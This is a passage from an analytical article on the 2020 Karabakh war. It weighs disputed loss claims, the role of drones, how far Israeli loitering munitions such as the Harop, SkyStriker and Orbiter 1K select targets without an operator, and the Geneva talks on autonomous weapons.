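Azerbaijan's running total of destroyed air-defence targets reached 61 on 7 October, but two days later the defence ministry put it at 27. That evening the ministry also cut its total for tanks and other armoured vehicles from 275 to 232 and its total for artillery from 286 to 242. The air-defence figure then rose slowly to the 73 that Aliyev announced after the war. Oryx has images of 34 destroyed missile systems and 14 radars, 48 in all. Aliyev's 73 is therefore believable if some losses went unfilmed, but the daily totals deserve little trust because of the sudden drop in October.

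Armenia's claims are much harder to believe. By 8 November its defence ministry claimed to have shot down 264 drones, 25 combat aircraft and 16 helicopters, but it produced no evidence. Apart from the An-2s, Oryx found images of only four lost Azerbaijani drones, two of them TB2s. Many of the 264 could have been loitering munitions, which Oryx does not count, but the ministry also claimed 784 tanks and other armoured vehicles, several times the number in Oryx's images. Nine days after the war the Armenian general Movses Hakobyan resigned and called all of the ministry's wartime statements lies.

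### Strikes on civilians

Amnesty International's *In the Line of Fire* (2021) names loitering munitions among the weapons Azerbaijan used, but the deaths it investigated in Karabakh mostly involved rockets. The closest it comes to documenting a drone strike is its account of an attack on the town of Martuni on the first morning of the war, which killed eight-year-old Victoria Gevorgyan. Her mother said a drone had struck, but a neighbour, who described 12 strikes in four minutes, thought the first was a Grad, an unguided artillery rocket. Witnesses saw drones overhead, but Amnesty could not establish which munitions hit the area or whether any came from the air.

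Human Rights Watch (2020) investigated attacks on Stepanakert and found cluster munitions and artillery rockets. In *New Research on Three Incidents from 2020 Conflict*, Williamson (2021) identifies the weapon used in a strike on a military hospital near Martakert as a satellite-guided version of the LAR-160, which is an Israeli-supplied rocket and not a loitering munition.

Two sources also report attacks on buses. Grasser mentions a drone strike on a civilian bus about 20 km inside Armenia at the start of the war, but does not name the weapon. Oryx lists a bus destroyed by a loitering munition, but describes it as carrying reinforcements. These may be different buses, so the reports do not establish that a loitering munition hit a civilian bus.

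### Did drones decide the war?

Hecht concludes that Azerbaijan could not have achieved what it did without drones, but that they did not win the war alone. The Israeli missile expert Uzi Rubin, whom Hecht quotes, argued soon after the war that drones had wiped out Armenia's air defences and then worn down its army until Azerbaijani troops could simply move in. Hecht's main objection is that the number of Azerbaijani dead, at least 2,900, is too high for such an easy victory. Azerbaijan's first ground attacks failed, and its army suffered further local defeats even after it broke through.

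Armenia's losses were not much heavier than Azerbaijan's. Azatutyun's *Քննչական կոմիտեն դարձյալ հստակեցրել է 44-օրյա պատերազմի զոհերի թիվը*, an Armenian-language report, gives the official toll as 3,755 soldiers and 78 civilians killed and 191 people missing. That is about 1.3 Armenian soldiers killed for each Azerbaijani soldier. Grasser repeats an estimate of 8,000 Armenian soldiers killed, which is more than twice the official figure and looks far too high.

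Grasser's comparison of the early attacks is some of the best evidence that air power was important. In the east, a column of 14 infantry fighting vehicles and three tanks advanced without air support along the shortest road to Stepanakert. The Armenian defenders stopped it, and by 3 October Azerbaijan had lost five of the fighting vehicles and two of the tanks. In the south, drones destroyed at least six guns and five rocket launchers, and the main Armenian line gave way on 3–4 October. The comparison is suggestive, but the southern attack was also the main effort and had heavy artillery support.

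Foreign military studies mostly agree with Hecht that drones mattered a great deal but did not transform warfare. Whelan sees the war as a reminder of the value of controlling the air. He thinks Azerbaijan succeeded because it combined drones with artillery and jamming, and because the presence of Turkish F-16s helped keep Armenia's few fighters out of the battle. Grasser notes that Azerbaijan needed more than six weeks to advance about 50 km. He thinks drones are good at wearing an army down but could not stop a fast armoured breakthrough, and that fighter aircraft remain necessary. He also warns that European armies, including France's, lack short-range defences against drones.

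Watling and Kaushal instead stress what the war meant for smaller countries. Azerbaijan had a defence budget of under $2 billion and no strong air force, yet it could hit targets deep behind the front. They believe that cheap loitering munitions can overwhelm defences built around expensive missiles, and they put the price of a Harpy, the Harop's predecessor, at about $70,000. Whelan gives a reported price of $10 million for a Harop, which is implausibly high for a single aircraft and may include launchers and other equipment. The Harop's true price matters to the argument but is not public.

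Armenia's own inquiry might have settled some of these questions, but its findings on drones and air defence remain secret. Parliament's ruling majority set up a commission in February 2022 to examine the defeat, and the opposition boycotted it, according to Oragark's *Sealed Report Doesn’t Exonerate Pashinyan, Opposition MP Says*. The commission delivered its report in September 2025, and the authorities then classified it and sent it to parliament's archive, where only people with a security clearance can read it, according to JAMnews' *Armenian society kept in dark over Karabakh war defeat*. An opposition member who read it said that it does not clear Pashinyan of responsibility. In October 2026, relatives of missing soldiers petitioned parliament to hold public hearings and publish the report, according to PAN.am's *Missing soldiers’ relatives demand publication of war report*.

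## How much the weapons do without an operator

### Who does what in an attack

Every loitering munition does some things automatically, but makers use the word "autonomous" for very different functions. Software that picks out a vehicle and attacks it takes over much more from the operator than an autopilot that circles over a valley. The table splits an attack into six steps and includes IAI's older Harpy for comparison. It uses the makers' descriptions, plus press accounts to fill gaps for the Orbiter 1K.

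| Step | Harop | SkyStriker | Orbiter 1K | Harpy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying to the area | Machine | Machine, though the operator can take over | Machine or operator | Machine |
| Searching | Operator, on video | Operator, on video | Machine or operator, depending on the account | Machine |
| Selecting a target | Operator | Operator | Machine or operator, depending on the account | Machine |
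| Approving the attack | Operator | Operator | Unclear | No approval after launch |
| Tracking and diving | Machine | Machine | Probably machine | Machine |
| Aborting | Operator | Operator, up to two seconds before impact | Operator | Machine, if the radar goes silent |

The entries for searching are the least certain, because IAI and Elbit both also write that the weapon itself can "locate" targets.

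### The Harop and the Harpy

In IAI's account of a Harop attack, a person watching video chooses the target. In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, Bode and Watts (2023) identify four points at which the operator can intervene. The operator sets the area where the aircraft waits, can change its course, inspects the target before approving the attack, and can call off the dive.

*Successful Flight Demonstrations for IAI's HAROP Loitering Munitions* (IsraelDefense, 2015), published before the fighting of April 2016, describes a control shelter from which a person could order or abort a Harop attack in real time. In demonstrations for a foreign customer, the aircraft circled for several hours before a target was selected.

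Some analysts nevertheless describe the Harop as needing no operator. In one account in Watts and Bode's catalogue, it attacks "with no human intervention, for example, by homing in on radar signals". The trade site Airforce Technology lists an "anti-radar homing system" as well as a camera, but also mentions a man in the loop.

The Harop would need an anti-radiation seeker to home on radars, and IAI's own documents are strong evidence that it has none. IAI's Harop brochure lists only a camera seeker. In Vayu Aerospace's *IAI's family of loitering attack systems*, a company source explains that IAI replaced the Harpy's radiation seeker with a camera and put a human operator in the attack loop. IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) calls the Mini Harpy, a smaller weapon, the only loitering munition with both kinds of seeker. That claim may be wrong about other makers' weapons, since Watts and Bode list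 both kinds on Taiwan's Chien Hsiang, but IAI is unlikely to have overlooked its own Harop.

Confusion between the Harop and the Harpy probably explains much of the disagreement. They have similar launch canisters and control stations, and some writers call the Harop the "Harpy 2". Watts and Bode classify the Harop as an anti-radiation system but list only cameras as its sensors.

The Harpy works without an operator after launch. IAI's *HARPY* (2025) describes it as "fully autonomous and independent". Its crew sends it to an area, where it searches for radar signals on preset frequencies and dives on a radar that emits one. If the radar switches off, the Harpy can break off the attack and go back to circling. The crew therefore decides to attack enemy radars in a certain area, but the weapon selects the particular radar. Watts and Bode do not list Azerbaijan among the Harpy's users.

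The targets reported in Karabakh are also more consistent with camera guidance than with homing on radar signals. A bus gives off no radar signal, and an S-300 launcher relies on separate radar vehicles. The Harop that Grasser identified just above a launcher at Kaghnut was therefore almost certainly guided by its camera. A strike on a working radar would be consistent with either method.

IAI's brochure says the Harop itself can "locate and identify" targets and plan its attack route, and IAI's current web page lists target "recognition" without mentioning an operator. This could mean that software picks out possible targets for the operator to consider. More likely, IAI is describing the aircraft and its crew as a single system, because the brochure also advertises a "man-in-the-loop attack".

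### What Elbit means by "fully autonomous"

In its brochure, Elbit Systems calls the SkyStriker "fully autonomous" and, in the same sentence, says that it strikes "operator-designated targets". The company says the aircraft navigates by itself while it cruises and loiters. To attack, it steers by an electro-optical "lock", in which the camera keeps the chosen target in view and the aircraft follows it down. A person still chooses the target. In 2017 an Elbit official, quoted by Watts and Bode, described this job as "really just dragging and dropping an icon on the screen".

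Elbit Systems called the weapon "remotely operated" when it introduced it that year. By July 2018 the company was calling it "fully autonomous" in its brochure, but the operator still designated the targets, so the change looks like marketing.

Valpolini reports in *New strike and surveillance systems from Elbit Systems* that the operator also takes the first step in arming the SkyStriker's warhead, by switching the aircraft to "armed". The warhead goes live only once the dive reaches a certain speed and attitude, both classified. Until then, the crew can bring the aircraft home like an ordinary drone.

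According to Elbit's 2017 announcement, the operator can call off a SkyStriker strike up to two seconds before impact. Elbit Systems' *Flies Like a UAS, Strikes Like a Missile* gives the sudden appearance of civilians as a reason to call off a strike, after which the aircraft returns to circling. At its top diving speed of 300 knots, the SkyStriker covers about 310 metres in two seconds, so the operator would have to notice the civilians before it came that close to the target.

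An abort also depends on the radio link, and jamming briefly disrupted Azerbaijani drones in Karabakh. The three makers' brochures do not cover what happens if the link fails after the operator has selected a target. IAI advertises the Harop's "immunity to GNSS jamming", but GNSS is satellite navigation, which is separate from the link that carries the operator's video and commands.

### The Orbiter 1K's "shoot and forget" mode

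Of the three weapons, the Orbiter 1K has the best published evidence for a mode in which it finds and attacks a target alone. sUAS News' *Aeronautics’ New Loitering Unmanned System, The Orbiter 1K, to launch at Paris* (2015) describes how the crew can either send it to a particular waypoint or assign it an area, which it "independently scans" before it "detects and destroys the target". Shephard Media's *Paris Air Show* (2015) attributes very similar wording to an official company statement, so the claim came from Aeronautics.

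FlightGlobal reported a "shoot and forget" mode, but added that the ground operator can bring the aircraft back if it does not detect its "planned target". That phrase suggests a target chosen before launch, which would make the mode less independent than the area search. By contrast, The War Zone, as Watts and Bode quote it, describes an operator who either flies the aircraft or watches its video throughout the mission. These accounts can all be true if the weapon has several modes. The employees' account of the 2017 demonstration, in which company representatives flew the aircraft themselves, fits the operator-controlled mode.

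Aeronautics had scaled back its claims by 2023, when its data sheet advertised only "advanced autonomous flight modes" and did not mention the aircraft choosing targets. The company may have dropped the feature, or the launch text may have exaggerated it.

EDR Magazine's *Orbiter 2, from ISR to Loitering Munition, the Aeronautics Sensor-to-Shooter mission package* lists automatic target recognition among the newer weapon's improvements over the 1K. If the 1K had no such software, it could hardly have told a military vehicle from any other object while searching alone. But the same list includes the ability to work without GPS, which Aeronautics already advertised for the 1K, so the recognition software might also be an upgrade of something the older aircraft had. It seems unlikely, but possible, that the 1K had a capable independent search mode in 2020.

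### What the catalogue can establish

Watts and Bode compiled their catalogue of 24 loitering munitions from public material: makers' brochures, defence ministries' statements, press reports, older catalogues and open-source research on social media. For each weapon, they record separately what it can do in an attack, what control a person has over targeting and how much it flies by itself. Separate records are more useful than a single label because a weapon can be highly automatic in flight and still need a person to choose its target.

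The catalogue was compiled without using the weapons or watching tests of them, and it presents its entries as indicative. Its main caution is that a weapon may have automatic features that an army never uses. The rules crews follow are seldom public, so the catalogue cannot show which modes Azerbaijan's crews used in Karabakh. It sometimes lists conflicting claims without deciding between them, as it does for the Harop.

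All 24 weapons appear to have some automatic navigation, but Bode and Watts name only eight that makers or others describe as having software to recognise targets or objects. None of the three Israeli weapons is among them. A weapon with a camera can't choose a target unless it can also interpret the picture, whereas the Harpy only has to match a radio signal.

Makers can also change how they describe a weapon when the earlier description becomes awkward. In 2021 a UN panel appeared to describe the Turkish Kargu-2 as having attacked people autonomously in Libya. Its maker, STM, replied that an operator carries out every mission. Bode and Watts point out that STM had earlier advertised "both autonomous and manual modes". Mitzer lists the Kargu among the weapons Azerbaijan used in 2020, so the uncertainty about modes in that war also extends to a Turkish weapon.

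### Does an operator's presence mean control?

Bode and Watts accept that most loitering munitions have an operator who approves the attack, and that such weapons are not clearly autonomous. They argue that the operator's control can still become "more nominal than meaningful". A crew may launch the weapon before knowing what the target will be, and the weapon can then search a wide area for hours. The larger the area and the longer the flight, the harder it is for a commander to foresee where it will strike and who will be nearby.

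They also worry that an operator deciding under pressure may trust a machine's suggestion too readily, or may know too little about the scene to question it. Supervising several aircraft at once would make this worse. An army that owns a weapon with an unused automatic mode may also be tempted to switch it on, since no specific treaty forbids it.

An operator who selects each target arguably still keeps control, however long the aircraft has been waiting. IAI says a person chooses where a Harop will strike before it dives, even if the location was unknown at launch. An artillery crew cannot recall a shell when a civilian car turns into the road. IAI's source in Vayu Aerospace makes this argument, citing the Harop's ability to abort seconds before impact. Bode and Watts themselves acknowledge the argument that time spent overhead may help an operator distinguish fighters from civilians better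 than a mortar or rocket crew could.

The reply is convincing against the worry about wide areas, at least when the video is clear and the link works. It is weaker against the worry about trusting the software, because the makers are vague about whether the operator or the software finds the target. If the software proposes targets, the operator may do little more than agree. This problem doesn't arise if the operator finds the target and the machine only follows it. The published evidence for the Harop and SkyStriker suggests that the operator finds the target, but it does not show how many aircraft each Azerbaijani operator handled or how long they had to decide.

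An operator in control of the weapon can still make a bad decision. If a Harop did hit the volunteers' bus in April 2016, its operator could have seen the bus clearly without knowing who was inside. The same problem would arise with the Orbiter 1K, which Aeronautics sells for use against people. Bode and Watts want a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, but even if every army obeyed it, an operator could still mistake a civilian for a soldier.

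### Were autonomous weapons used in Karabakh?

An autonomous weapon is commonly defined as one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further intervention by an operator. The Harpy meets this definition. The Harop and SkyStriker do not when used as their makers describe, because a person selects the target, although the weapon controls its own dive. The Orbiter 1K would meet the definition in the area-search mode described in the 2015 launch text, if that mode worked as advertised. But no public evidence ties the 1K to a particular strike in 2020, in that mode or any other.

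Azerbaijan probably did not use the Israeli weapons autonomously. This conclusion rests mostly on how the weapons are designed, because the strike videos can add very little evidence. Bode and Watts similarly wrote in 2023 that armies did not appear to be using loitering munitions as autonomous weapons.

Video from a TB2 overhead can show that an aircraft dived and what it hit, and footage from the munition's own camera can show that it kept a target in view all the way down. Neither shows whether a person or software chose the target, because a lock placed by either can look the same on screen. A smooth dive onto a moving truck proves only that the tracking worked. A late change of aim, or a dive broken off when someone appears, would be better evidence of a person at the controls, although even that could be automatic. Azerbaijan chose which clips to release, so footage of aborted attacks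 may never have been published.

Recordings of the control station's screen and the crew's conversation, or the weapon's mission log, would be better evidence. Testimony from operators would also help. Wreckage might reveal a radar receiver, which would reopen the question about the Harop, but it would not show whether the crew had used the receiver.

### The Geneva talks

Governments have long discussed rules on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus, so a few reluctant states can slow the talks. By 2023, according to Bode and Watts, more states were coming to favour a two-part approach: banning weapons that can operate without human control and regulating autonomy in the rest.

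In November 2023 the treaty's members asked a group of government experts to work out the elements of an agreement, without deciding in advance whether it would be legally binding. The group was due to report to the treaty's review conference in Geneva in November 2026. The United States has generally preferred nonbinding measures.

The wording of any agreement could greatly affect how it applies to weapons like those used in Karabakh. A rule about how armies use a weapon would allow a Harop whose operator picks every target, but inspectors, like anyone watching the strike videos, would have difficulty telling whether an operator had done so. A rule about what a weapon can do would be easier to check, because inspectors could examine its sensors and software. It could also cover an Orbiter 1K with a working area-search mode, even if its owner had never switched that mode on.
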